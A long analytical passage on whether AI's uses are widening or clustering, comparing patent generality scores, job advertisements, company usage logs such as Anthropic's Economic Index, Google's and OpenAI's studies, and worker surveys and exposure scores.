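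Part of the explanation is how they calculated it. Hall and Trajtenberg scored each patent separately, but Hötte and colleagues pooled all the citations to a group and calculated one score. Suppose ten technologies are cited equally often, each by a different single field. Each scores 0, but the pool scores 0.90. The group "all patents" is the largest possible pool, so its score of 0.82 is a poor guide to the typical patent. Climate technology scores highest for a similar reason, because the label covers anything that cuts emissions, from solar panels to home insulation. Hötte and colleagues acknowledge that this makes climate patents inherently more diverse.

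They also left out citations from a patent's own section. Computing belongs to the physics section, but its closest neighbours, chips and telecommunications, belong to the electrical one. Suppose 60 percent of the remaining citations come from the electrical section and the other 40 percent are spread evenly over the seven sections left. The score is then 0.62, the same as computing's. These shares are invented, but they show how heavy citation from one closely related section can lower the score of a technology that every other section also uses.

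Computing also scores low on the second measure, at 1.00 against an average of 1.27. Pooling can't explain this score, because the measure starts from individual patents. A more likely cause is that, as with electricity, most users never have reason to cite computing patents.

Graham and Iacopetta got the opposite result, with software patents scoring well above average for breadth. They used US patent classes, and their definition of software covers 13 of them. Citations between those 13 classes counted as breadth, as they did for organic chemistry. The same technology can therefore score far above or far below average, depending on the classes used.

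Among patents granted in the 1990s, nanotechnology scored 0.80 on the index and computing 0.64. A forecaster who used the index to choose the technology with the wider future would therefore have picked nanotechnology, the less successful of the two. Hötte and colleagues conclude that their measures work well because biochemistry and climate technology score highly on them, but the status of both candidates is itself in question. AI scores between computing and nanotechnology on both measures, so its scores are almost no help in predicting which one it will resemble, and a higher score would bring it closer to nanotechnology.

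On this evidence, growth is a better signal. Computing patents grew by 13 percent a year over the three decades and wireless patents by 21 percent, compared with 5 percent for all patents and 13 to 16 percent for AI. But nanotechnology's 17 percent in the 1990s almost matched computing's 19 percent, so growth in that decade alone would not have distinguished the two either.

### Fewer techniques, more uses

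In 2018 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos used research papers and a directory of technology companies to study deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. They found that deep learning had grown quickly and spread into new research fields, and concluded that it fitted the definition of a general-purpose technology.

Two years later the same team warned that AI could become locked into one approach before researchers had explored the others. According to Hötte and colleagues' summary, AI research had turned sharply towards deep learning for images and language, and measures of its diversity had stopped rising. Klinger and colleagues blamed the growing influence of a few private companies.

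AI research narrowed in its techniques, which can happen because the range of uses is growing. If one technique starts to work for translation, image recognition and programming, researchers will drop its rivals in all three. Hötte and colleagues found no matching decline in patents, where AI's generality held steady and its combinations with other technologies became more diverse after 2010. A forecaster who took the narrowing of research as a sign of narrow scope would have been badly wrong about the next few years.

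According to the trade outlet PPC Land, a June 2025 OECD paper by Flavio Calvino, Daniel Haerle and Sarah Liu found generative AI patents in more than 21 areas of application between 2000 and 2023. Software had 32,780 patents, life and medical sciences 5,994, business solutions 5,473, and banking and finance 1,420. The patents cover many areas, but software has more than five times as many as the next largest, so the figures could support either the view that uses are spreading or the view that they are clustering.

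Citations of generative AI patents come closer to an early signal. More than 80 percent of the patents from 2010 to 2020 received at least one citation within three years of publication. Over the same three-year window, patents published in 2018 drew citations from 34 technology fields, including medical technology, transport and logistics. Those fields could have been counted in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

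As with Petralia's vocabulary count, one match is enough to add a field, so 34 fields is impressive only if other technologies with similar numbers of patents reached far fewer. Calvino, Haerle and Liu concluded that generative AI shows the three traits of a general-purpose technology, but thought its productivity gains might take years to appear, as electricity's did.

### The job-advertisement test

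In a study first circulated in 2019 and published in 2023, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis tried to do without patents by using job advertisements. They reasoned that an employer who wants to use a new technology usually has to hire someone who understands it, and says so in the advertisement. A forecaster can read advertisements within weeks, without waiting for inventors to cite patents.

They compared machine learning with other emerging technologies, including blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing. They judged pervasiveness by how many industries advertised for each skill. They also looked at advertisements for research jobs, since a firm that hires researchers to work with a technology is probably inventing something with it. They found that a group made up of machine learning and related data-science skills was the most likely of these to be a general-purpose technology.

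The design has advantages over most of the tests described so far. It ranks several candidates at the same date, including some that have since disappointed, using only information available then. An early measurement should also tend to last, if the stable mix of industries that Kalyani and colleagues found is typical.

So far the ranking has held up. Blockchain's surviving uses are nearly all in finance, while organisations now use AI for many kinds of office work. But this is one correct prediction from a short list of technologies, and several people made the same prediction without using job advertisements. The test also came late in machine learning's development, since by 2019 it was already well established in search engines, advertising and speech recognition. To measure how often the method raises false alarms, someone would have to apply it to advertisements from around 2010 for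 a much longer list of technologies, and count how many of those with high scores stayed narrow in use.

The method is also becoming less suitable for AI. In 2019 a firm that wanted to use machine learning generally needed employees who could build or adapt a model. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, accountants and nurses have been able to use AI without that skill, and few employers advertise for the ability to use a chatbot. Advertisements for machine-learning skills now mostly reflect demand for people who build AI systems, so AI can spread to more fields without any change in the advertisements.

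## What logs of AI use show

When an accountant asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet, the company that runs the chatbot has a record of it, but patents and job advertisements don't. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all published summaries of such records. Nobody kept anything comparable for steam or electricity. Because the records cover what people do with the technology and analysts can read them within weeks, they should allow an early test of whether AI's uses are widening or clustering. However, each log covers only one company's customers, who also move between that company's products.

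### How companies sort conversations that nobody reads

The Anthropic Economic Index, a regular series of reports, uses a random million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product for individuals, and another million records from the programming interface that firms use to build Claude into their own software. Claude matches each record to the O\*NET task that fits it best. Staff see only the totals that pass a privacy filter.

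*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 14.7 million interactions with Gemini, Google's AI, from two weeks in April 2026. Software strips out personal details, separates work from other uses, summarises each conversation and groups similar summaries. It then discards any group with fewer than ten users and matches the rest to occupations and tasks. To check the matching, the team had a model write conversations about known tasks and counted how often the software identified the right task.

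Neither company can see whether anyone used the answer. Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded, and in November 2025 it judged that 67 percent did on Claude.ai and 49 percent did through the programming interface. A count of the tasks people bring to AI will therefore overstate the application frontier. Few people tried the tasks that are missing from the log, perhaps because they expected AI to fail or because the idea never occurred to them, and the log doesn't show which.

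Chatbot logs also miss the use of other kinds of AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, listed more than 2,600 specialised models for jobs such as predicting the structure of proteins. The scientists they surveyed used such models about as much as they used coding assistants, but a log of conversations with Gemini includes none of their use of the specialised models.

The way conversations are sorted can change between reports. Anthropic used one Claude model to classify its August 2025 sample and a newer one for November's. It describes the effect of such switches as modest, but the top-ten share moved by only one percentage point between those samples, so the switch could explain it. Outsiders have had little chance to check such results. In 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations each, which it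 believes no AI company had allowed before.

### The top-ten share from January 2025 to February 2026

The Economic Index is the longest published series on concentration in AI use. The table gives the top-ten share for O\*NET tasks.

| Sample | Claude.ai | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

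Until November, the figures pointed to clustering. The most common task, fixing software errors, made up 6 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 10 percent of business records. Anthropic suggested that the most valuable uses were still producing outsized value even as the models got better at a wider range of tasks. Three months later, the task's share of Claude.ai conversations had fallen to its lowest level in the series, while its share of business records had barely changed.

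### Why the share fell in February

Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to coding moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic runs through the programming interface, and to a change in the mix of other uses.

In November, the top ten tasks made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations. If six of every 100 conversations, all from those tasks, had moved to another product and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen to 19 percent (18 of the remaining 94). A shift that small would account for the whole fall without anyone finding a new use for AI.

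Under this explanation, coding's share of Claude.ai would have dropped from 34 percent to about 30, and the published figures disagree on whether it did. Anthropic puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February, one point above November, which suggests little migration. But it also reports that the category's share on Claude.ai had fallen by 18 percent since August, which would bring it to about 30 percent from the 36 percent it gave for August. Claude Code was growing, and Anthropic reports that its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

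Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent, while work stayed at 46 percent. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries, and part of the rise in personal use to casual users who began signing up in larger numbers around February. Weekends can't explain the rise in personal use, because both samples ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday.

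A shift from coursework to personal use lowers the top-ten share if students' requests fall into fewer tasks than other people's. If, to use invented figures, a third of coursework conversations and a tenth of personal ones were in the top ten, a seven-point shift from coursework to personal use would lower the share by about 1.6 points, or a third of the drop.

Most of the February fall therefore looks like the result of work moving between products and a change in who was using Claude.ai. The personal requests were about topics such as sports results, product comparisons and home maintenance. People are using AI in more parts of everyday life, but the classifier's only categories are occupational tasks, so it can label a householder's question about a dripping tap as a repair worker's task. Anthropic found that Claude.ai use had spread to lower-wage tasks, with the average wage for the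 matching work falling from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and attributed this mainly to such questions and to coding moving off Claude.ai.

The fall could disappear if the two products were combined. To use invented weights, if the programming interface had carried half of all traffic in November and 70 percent in February, the weighted average of the two top-ten shares would have risen from 28 to 29 percent. Anthropic also notes that, on the business side, Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. This spreads coding over more tasks and holds down the top-ten share.

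#### What changed in June 2026

The series stops in February because Anthropic changed its method for the next report. It now samples conversations continuously instead of for a week at a time, and combines data from chats and Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks. That report doesn't include a top-ten share or a count of newly seen tasks.

The mix of uses in a log depends on when the log was taken. About 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends, which averages about 39 percent over a week. That is above November's 35 percent but below February's 42, so some of the rise in personal use appears to have lasted, though the comparison is rough because the earlier samples did not include Cowork. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.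 Google's two-week sample also included that deadline.

The June report also sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what they produce. Explanations, documents and guidance, the three most common, account for 43 percent of conversations. In February, ten tasks from a catalogue of nearly 19,000 accounted for 19 percent. Neither percentage means much unless the reader knows how finely the analyst divided the uses.

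### Newly seen tasks

The number of parts of the economy that appear in the log at all is more relevant to scope. Anthropic's early work found that 36 percent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Combining all samples up to November 2025 raised that to 49 percent. Anthropic found that adding February's sample barely changed the figure. Almost every task in the new sample had appeared in an earlier one, and far fewer were new than in the previous report.

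Concentration and coverage have given conflicting signals about whether AI use is clustering or widening. During 2025, the top-ten share rose, which suggests clustering, but coverage grew, which suggests widening. In February, the top-ten share fell but coverage stalled. A forecaster with only one of these measures would have misjudged the other each time.

Coverage is cumulative, so an occupation that stopped using AI would still count. Part of the rise from 36 to 49 percent must come from pooling several samples, because a larger pool includes more rare tasks. Each sample is also fixed at a million conversations. If traffic doubled because many new people asked for recipes, the share of a task with the same number of users as before would halve, and the task could fall below the 15 conversations it needs to be counted.

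There are several explanations for the shortage of new tasks in February, and they imply different forecasts.

#### A closed frontier

People may already have found most of the tasks that the models of early 2026 could do. The timing of the February sample gives this clustering reading some support. The sample came three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coincided with the release of Opus 4.6, so the models had just improved, but few new tasks had appeared. On the threshold account, clustering that persists while a technology improves is evidence of narrow scope.

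Three months is a short time, though. A person can try a better chatbot the same day, but a hospital or an insurer may have to change its procedures first, which can take a long time, as it did with electric motors. The February figures would look much the same whether AI had run out of new tasks or the next adopters were still preparing.

#### A finite catalogue

New tasks would also stop appearing if the log had covered nearly the whole catalogue, but Claude.ai users had covered only a little over 3,000 of nearly 19,000 tasks. Many of the others are physical, so a fairer comparison uses only cognitive tasks. Iscenko and colleagues saw meaningful Gemini use in about 20 percent of all tasks. Cognitive tasks made up 73 percent of those but only about half of the catalogue, so only about three in ten cognitive tasks had appeared.

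O\*NET's wording may still limit the count. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Chin and Richmond, 2026), found that 61.5 percent of work messages from a group of ChatGPT users concerned tasks that many occupations share, such as writing emails. O\*NET describes tasks separately for each occupation, so a classifier that must choose one task for each conversation can put all the emails under one occupation's description and leave similar tasks elsewhere looking unused. This may explain some of the 16,000 missing tasks.

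#### One company's users

About 30 percent of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which is close to those jobs' share of Claude use. Only 4 percent of American workers hold such jobs. New tasks could therefore stop appearing in a log of Claude use because no new kinds of users were joining.

Google's data offer a partial check on Anthropic's figures, since its AI products have a far broader public. The Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users in May 2026, and Google's AI search mode had over a billion. Iscenko and colleagues found that around 30 percent of occupations had Gemini use in at least a quarter of their tasks. This is lower than either of Anthropic's figures, so the broader public did not reveal a wider range of uses. However, Google counted a task only if it had at least 25 users, and only about 14 percent of the conversations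 outside its programming interface concerned work. Iscenko and colleagues warn that the two companies' figures are not fully comparable.

The percentages could also be similar even if the tasks differ. If Google's list included many tasks that Anthropic's lacked, the two together would show a much wider frontier than either alone. Comparing the lists would test the explanation directly and require no new data.

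### Many occupations, few tasks in each

In the Google study, AI use looks broader when counted by occupation than by task. Iscenko and colleagues found that 68 percent of occupations each had at least 50 people worldwide who had used Gemini for work. These occupations, which include farmers and foresters, employ 88 percent of American workers. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for only 21 percent of the tasks. Only 3 percent of occupations had use in at least three quarters of their tasks.

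Fifty users worldwide is a low threshold, and lasers would have met a similar one in many fields by 1970. A forecaster should read the 68 percent as the share of fields in which someone has started using AI. It resembles the 2018 count of announced blockchain projects, except that it measures actual use rather than plans.

The gaps are mostly in physical work. In 29 percent of occupations, including food preparation workers, fast-food cooks, refuse collectors and police patrol officers, every task had fewer than 25 users. Manual tasks make up 28 percent of the catalogue but only about 5 percent of Gemini's work interactions. People who use Gemini for manual work are overwhelmingly looking something up or learning how to do a task. Car mechanics, for example, ask about testing parts and rewiring systems. They also send images and video more than twice as often as the average work user.

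AI use is spread more widely outside work. More than 86 percent of conversations with Google's chat products were unrelated to a job, and these conversations covered activities that fill 98 percent of Americans' waking time. That figure is based on a list of only about 300 activities, so each is broad and easy to cover. People used Gemini for government services and civic obligations almost twenty times as much as the time they spend on these would predict.

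### New users, old users and richer countries

Anthropic also compared Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months before the February sample with newer users. The top ten tasks made up 20.7 percent of the longer-standing users' activity and 22.2 percent of the newer users'. This difference could mean that people find more uses as they gain experience.

Both figures are above the 19 percent for all users, which is possible only if the two groups favour different tasks or Anthropic used different data for the two calculations. Suppose 30 percent of programmers' conversations are about their most common task, and 30 percent of students' conversations are about a different one. If the groups are equal in size and neither does the other's top task, each of these tasks makes up only 15 percent of all conversations. A service that gains a second kind of user will therefore look more varied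 even if nobody changes what they do.

Requests typical of the longest-standing users include AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while those typical of the newest users include writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party. Personal use made up 44 percent of the newest users' conversations and 38 percent of those from people who had joined a year earlier.

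Experience may also extend what people can do with AI by making them better at using it. Longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users' did. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 after it also allowed for the model, the country and the type of use. But people who tried Claude and gave up are missing from the longer-standing group, which probably makes experience look more useful than it is. Finding out whether individuals broaden their use would require following the same people from their first month.

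Another way to guess at future use is to treat countries that already use AI heavily as examples of later stages of adoption. Anthropic found that coursework is most common in countries with low income per person and personal use in rich ones, and noted that Microsoft researchers had seen the same pattern. Anthropic's explanation is that early adopters have a few specific purposes, such as programming or study, and that use becomes more varied as more people join. If so, the mix of uses in poorer countries should come to resemble the mix in richer ones.

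American states do not fit this explanation well, because those with heavier use of Claude have a larger share of work use, not personal use. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in ways unrelated to how far AI has spread. Their residents can more easily pay for a subscription, and they have more free time and better internet access. New users in poorer countries are also unlikely to explain February's change, since the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person increased their share of the total from 45 to 48 percent between the two samples.

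Forecasts from a few months of logs can be unstable. Comparing logs from August and November 2025, Anthropic estimated that use per person would even out across American states within two to five years, roughly ten times faster than earlier technologies spread. After one more sample, it raised the estimate to five to nine years.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI has studied how existing tasks spread to people in other occupations, which a count of tasks would miss. Chin and Richmond compared each of over 800,000 work-related messages, sent by American users from their individual ChatGPT accounts, with the occupation the user had given when signing up for ChatGPT Business. The study covered eight groups of workers, including engineers, designers, lawyers and salespeople.

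Excluding messages about tasks that many occupations share, 43.5 percent of messages concerned work that normally belongs to someone else's job. This share ranged from 28 percent in one group to 77 percent in customer service. Such messages made up 16.8 percent of all messages. Salespeople ask ChatGPT to calculate financial data, and workers in all seven groups outside engineering ask it to troubleshoot software.

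Some kinds of work spread across occupations much more than others. Marketing tasks made up an average of 8.9 percent of messages from people in other occupations and engineering tasks 7.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for design tasks. Designers had the largest share of messages about other occupations' work, at 35.2 percent. An AI tool can therefore be popular in a field without leading many people outside it to do that field's work.

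This looks like the crossover inventions that took electricity into other trades. The evidence is weaker in one respect, because Chin and Richmond can't tell whether these people did such work before they had AI. The study dropped messages about work outside the eight groups, such as healthcare, so it can't show whether AI is reaching fields beyond them. It is also a single snapshot, so the 43.5 percent may be rising, steady or falling.

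*Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's study of its Copilot assistant, uses O\*NET's list of work activities and distinguishes work that people hand over to AI from work they do with its help. If a cook asks how to adapt a recipe for forty guests, the cook is preparing food, while the AI is doing arithmetic and giving instructions. AI use is spread over cooking, plumbing and farming when counted by what users are trying to do, but most of it falls under a few headings, such as explaining and writing, when counted by what the AI does.

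The same log can show AI use as spread out or clustered, depending on whether one counts users' purposes or what the AI does for them. Railways posed the same problem because they had one generic use that most of the economy relied on. Users' purposes are the better measure of scope, since a technology that only gives explanations can still serve every field that needs them. What the AI does is a better guide to depth, meaning how much the technology changes each field. A farmer who only asks AI questions has much less reason to reorganise the farm than one whose machinery AI can run.

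### Three logs of one profession

In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use its AI, which allows comparison between companies within a single field. The studies differ on what scientists mostly use AI for.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions and found that data analysis was the most common use. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

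The logs disagree partly because they use different units. A scientist may send twenty short messages about one paragraph and analyse a whole data set in a single session, so counting messages gives writing more weight. The users also differ, because OpenAI studied people on a plan for academics and Anthropic studied sessions on its consumer plans. Even so, a forecaster with only one of these logs would have named the wrong leading use for at least one of the other companies.

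Unlike the top-ten series, Anthropic's study compares AI use with how researchers divide their time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
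| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data analysis accounts for a third of Claude sessions, but this is only mild clustering. Researchers already spend more than a quarter of their time on data analysis, so its share of sessions is only about 1.2 times its share of their time. Human work is concentrated too, so a top-ten share of 19 or 24 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the working day the same ten tasks take up.

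There is a real gap in data gathering, where AI use is well under half what the share of time spent on it would predict. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's explanation is that much of this work is physical. The low figure for generating ideas has more possible causes. Some scientists prefer to think up their own, some doubt that AI is good at it, and some do it in sessions that the classifier files under another activity.

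The results also depend on which product the logs come from. Ideas and hypotheses made up 2.1 percent of sessions in Claude Code, 4.2 percent in the chat products and 8 percent in a separate sample from Claude Science, which Anthropic released in test form in June 2026. If scientists moved from Claude Code to Claude Science, how scientists use AI would seem to change in either product's logs, even if they were doing the same work.

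## What surveys of workers and firms show

Surveys can measure what share of nurses or lawyers use AI because they also reach people who don't use it, while a company's logs cover only people who use its product. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the first nationally representative American figures on generative AI use for individual work tasks.

### Asking workers about their ten main tasks

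Bick and colleagues used the Real-Time Population Survey, a repeated online survey of about 5,000 American adults per round. They asked about tasks in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026, and reached nearly 14,000 workers in all.

Each worker typed in a job title and saw the ten most important activities O\*NET lists for that occupation. Workers ticked the activities they perform, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helps them with. A task's adoption rate, the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, directly measures depth.

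The respondents belong to a paid online panel, so they may be more comfortable with software than most people. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official labour statistics, and their estimate of ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that recruited people by postal address.

The ten-task limit is a bigger problem for forecasting scope. A worker who uses AI for a task that isn't on the list has nowhere to record it, and the OpenAI study of ChatGPT users found that people often use AI for work that normally belongs to other occupations. The survey can therefore show AI spreading through the listed tasks but not beyond them.

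### Widespread but shallow

Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 33 to 45 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). How widely use has spread across occupations and tasks depends on how many users an occupation or task must have to count as using generative AI.

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations above that level | Tasks above that level |
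|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 74% |
| 20% | 81% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 3% |
| 70% | 16% | 0% |

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Rates of AI use are higher for occupations than for tasks because a worker counts as a user if AI helps with any part of the job. Among computer and information research scientists, for example, 87 percent use AI, but the rate for the top task, reading documents to gather technical information, is about 61 percent.

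For at least ten tasks, including driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, no respondents reported using AI. But a task needed only 20 responses to be included. If 5 percent of the people doing a task used AI for it, a sample of 20 would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

Breadth and depth of use can lead to different forecasts. Suppose an economy has 100 fields of equal size and two technologies, Deep and Thin. Everyone in 20 fields uses Deep, and nobody else does. A fifth of the workers in every field use Thin, so the two technologies have the same number of users. A forecaster who looks at breadth would expect Thin to have the wider scope, which it already has by the usual definition. A forecaster who looks at depth would notice that four in five workers in every field have not used Thin so far. They may be slow to adopt it, or it may suit only a minority of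 workers.

Generative AI looks more like Thin, as lasers did in 1970 and nanotechnology did in the mid-2000s. It is already much deeper than they were at that stage, since in the middle occupation between 40 and 50 percent of workers use it. (The calculation gives larger occupations more weight.)

Counting the people in each occupation who use AI can also overstate what AI does in a field. Almost every occupation involves some writing, so a nurse who uses AI only to tidy up emails adds to the figure for nursing. The task figures are a better guide because they concern the most important parts of each job.

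The published breadth figures pool all four waves, so they don't show whether breadth rose between August 2025 and May 2026. But Bick and colleagues report that the ranking of tasks was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 between waves. The early ranking seems to last, as with electricity and computing.

### Marking the exposure scores

Before anyone could measure how workers use generative AI, economists estimated which jobs it could help with. These estimates, called *exposure scores*, are forecasts of scope, and researchers can check them against adoption rates.

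Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored occupations by how well machine learning suited them. Webb (2020) scored jobs by how much their tasks overlapped with the text of patents. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) compared the abilities each occupation needs with those AI systems had demonstrated. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) judged whether a language model at the level of GPT-4 could at least double productivity in each task, and gave three versions of the measure with increasingly generous assumptions about what the model could do.

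| Score | Variation in adoption explained across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 | Under 1% | Not available |
| Webb, 2020 | 23% | Not available |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 53% | Not available |
| Eloundou and colleagues, strictest version | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, middle version | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, most generous version | 50% | 44% |

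(Bick and colleagues give the range across occupations as 5 to 53 percent, which leaves out the 2018 score.)

Felten and colleagues' result comes closer to a proper early test than most patent evidence, because they published their score the year before ChatGPT appeared and it covers occupations that adopted little AI as well as those that adopted a lot. But nobody knew in 2021 which score would do best. A forecaster who picked one of the six scores at random would have explained about 28 percent of the variation on average.

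The strictest measure from Eloundou and colleagues, which counted only what the model could do unaided, was almost no help in predicting which occupations would adopt it, and did far worse than their most generous measure.

Even a good score only ranks occupations. It doesn't predict whether the top one will reach 30 percent adoption or 90 percent. Scores also predict individual use poorly. A worker's exact occupation explains only about 18 percent of the variation in who uses AI, and the best scores explain about 9 percent.

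#### Where the forecasts missed

Bick and colleagues converted the most generous Eloundou score into a predicted adoption rate and listed the largest misses.

| Occupation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |

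One explanation is that confidential records, compliance rules and standardised procedures hold back clerical workers, while people who control how they do their own work find uses that the scores missed. The explanation for clerical workers is more convincing, because data entry keyers, insurance clerks and customer service staff show the same gap. The higher-than-predicted use in other occupations may owe more to chance. Some occupations had as few as 20 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way when the true rate is 50 percent, and the largest misses tend to come from the noisiest figures.

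#### The German survey

Exposure predicted adoption less well in Germany. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a representative 2024 survey of German employees, linked to records on the workers and their workplaces. Exposure alone explained 14 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations.

One explanation for why exposure and adoption differ is that exposure measures whether AI can do a task, while adoption depends on whether AI is cheaper than the person doing it now. Suppose that checking an insurance claim with AI costs €4, including the time to correct its mistakes. A clerk who earns €30 an hour and checks ten claims an hour costs €3 a claim, so the firm gains nothing from AI. If the clerk checks only five, each claim costs €6 and AI is worth using, although the task's exposure score is the same.

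An index that takes these costs into account explains almost 60 percent of the variation. That figure overstates how well the index would forecast adoption, because Lindenlaub and colleagues inferred the cost of using AI for each task partly from which workers had already adopted it. The drug-repurposing baseline that scored 97.9 percent on its own data had a similar advantage. A fairer test would estimate the costs from the 2024 survey and use them to predict adoption in a later one.

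### Why logs look more concentrated

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, after sorting all four into the same 332 work activities.

| Source | Share of the ten largest activities | Largest activity |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 22% | Directing an organisation's operations, 4% |
| Anthropic | 46% | Designing computer systems, 17% |
| OpenAI | 53% | Editing documents, 15% |
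| Microsoft | 61% | Gathering information, 23% |

These shares are not comparable with Anthropic's own top-ten shares on Claude.ai, although the survey's 22 percent happens to fall within Anthropic's range of 19 to 24 percent. Anthropic divides use among nearly 19,000 tasks instead of 332, and sorting the same conversations into fewer categories raises the share of the largest ten.

The logs and the survey differ partly because a task's share of a log depends on how many people do the task, what fraction of them use AI for it, and how many messages each user sends. Suppose 40 of every 100 workers write emails and 10 draft contracts, and half of each group use AI. If each user sends one message for emails and eight for contracts, the log contains 20 messages about emails and 40 about contracts. Contracts look twice as common, although four times as many people use AI for emails and the adoption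 rates are equal.

According to Bick and colleagues, the main problem is that classifiers usually lack information about the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a paper, the matching O\*NET activity for the professor's job is "Research topics in area of expertise". A classifier given only the request is likely to choose a general data-analysis activity, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

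Vague requests from many occupations are classified under a few generic activities. Over 15 percent of the OpenAI messages fall under editing documents, but only 2.4 percent of American workers have an occupation for which O\*NET lists that activity. Lawyers and researchers edit constantly, but O\*NET counts their editing as part of drafting legal documents or writing reports. A single activity accounts for 50 to 64 percent of the disagreement between the survey and each log, measured by squared differences.

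Estimates of scope that infer tasks from conversations, and occupations from those tasks, are less reliable when workers use AI for tasks associated with other occupations. If a lawyer's editing counts as an editor's work, the estimate overstates how much editors use AI and understates its use in law. The OpenAI study of eight groups of workers avoided some of this error because it had data on its users' occupations.

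But the survey has the opposite bias. Workers can tick only activities from their own occupation's list, so a lawyer and a researcher who both use AI for editing have to record it under different headings, which makes their use look more spread out than it is. Editing accounts for 0.1 percent of AI use in the survey, which is surely too low. When earlier waves asked about basic activities instead, writing was the most common use, as in OpenAI's data. The survey also counts a worker's use of AI for a task once, whether it happens hourly or weekly, while a log counts every request.

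Timing may add to the difference, because the Anthropic data in the comparison come from a March 2025 release, five months before the first survey wave.

The survey is better for judging how many occupations AI has reached, because it starts from the occupation, while the logs are better for judging how concentrated the activity is. Logs from different companies correlate only weakly with one another (0.08 to 0.38), so the choice of company matters about as much as the choice between logs and a survey.

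### Does one use lead to another?

People doing the same tasks differ widely in whether they use AI for them, with some using it across much of their job and others not at all. The task explains about 11 percent of this variation. Adding workers' age, education, race and sex raises the share explained to 13 percent, and adding the identity of each worker raises it to 44 percent.

Bick and colleagues suggest that learning explains part of this, because someone who has worked out how to use AI for one purpose can more easily use it for another. They tested the idea in three ways.

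- **Experience.** Among workers who use AI for at least one task, those who had already used it six months earlier use it for 0.43 more tasks. Enthusiasts start early, however, and may use AI more widely for that reason alone.
- **Other tasks.** Bick and colleagues predicted each person's AI use in their other tasks from how often everyone else uses AI for those tasks. For example, two office workers may both schedule meetings, but one also writes research reports, for which AI is popular, and the other arranges deliveries, for which it isn't. If the report writer also uses AI more for scheduling, something has probably carried over. A 10-point rise in AI use for other tasks went with a rise of 5.4 to 7.0 points for the task in question.
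- **Home.** Workers whose tasks made AI use at work likely were also more likely to use it outside work. Using AI at work raised the chance of using it at home by about 50 percentage points, with a standard error of 13.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker than the figure of 5.4 suggests, because that figure comes from comparing people within broad occupational groups. When Bick and colleagues compared people within the same detailed occupation, it fell to 1.3, with a 95 percent interval from about −5 to 8. They call the lower figure unreliable because people in the same detailed occupation do such similar tasks that little is left to compare. That is a fair reason to ignore it, but it means the main result comes from comparing people in different jobs. Their employers may also differ in whether they pay for AI, and paying for it would raise use in every task without anyone learning anything.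 Employer payment is a less natural explanation for the result on home use, though people in computer-heavy jobs may simply like computers.

A forecast depends heavily on how much AI use in one task raises use in others. If a better model directly raises use by 10 points in every task, the total rise is 10/(1 − s) points, where s is the strength of this carry-over.

| Comparison | Strength of carry-over, s | Total rise in use |
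|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.70 | 34 points |
| Same broad occupation | 0.55 | 22 points |
| Same detailed occupation | 0.13 | 11 points |

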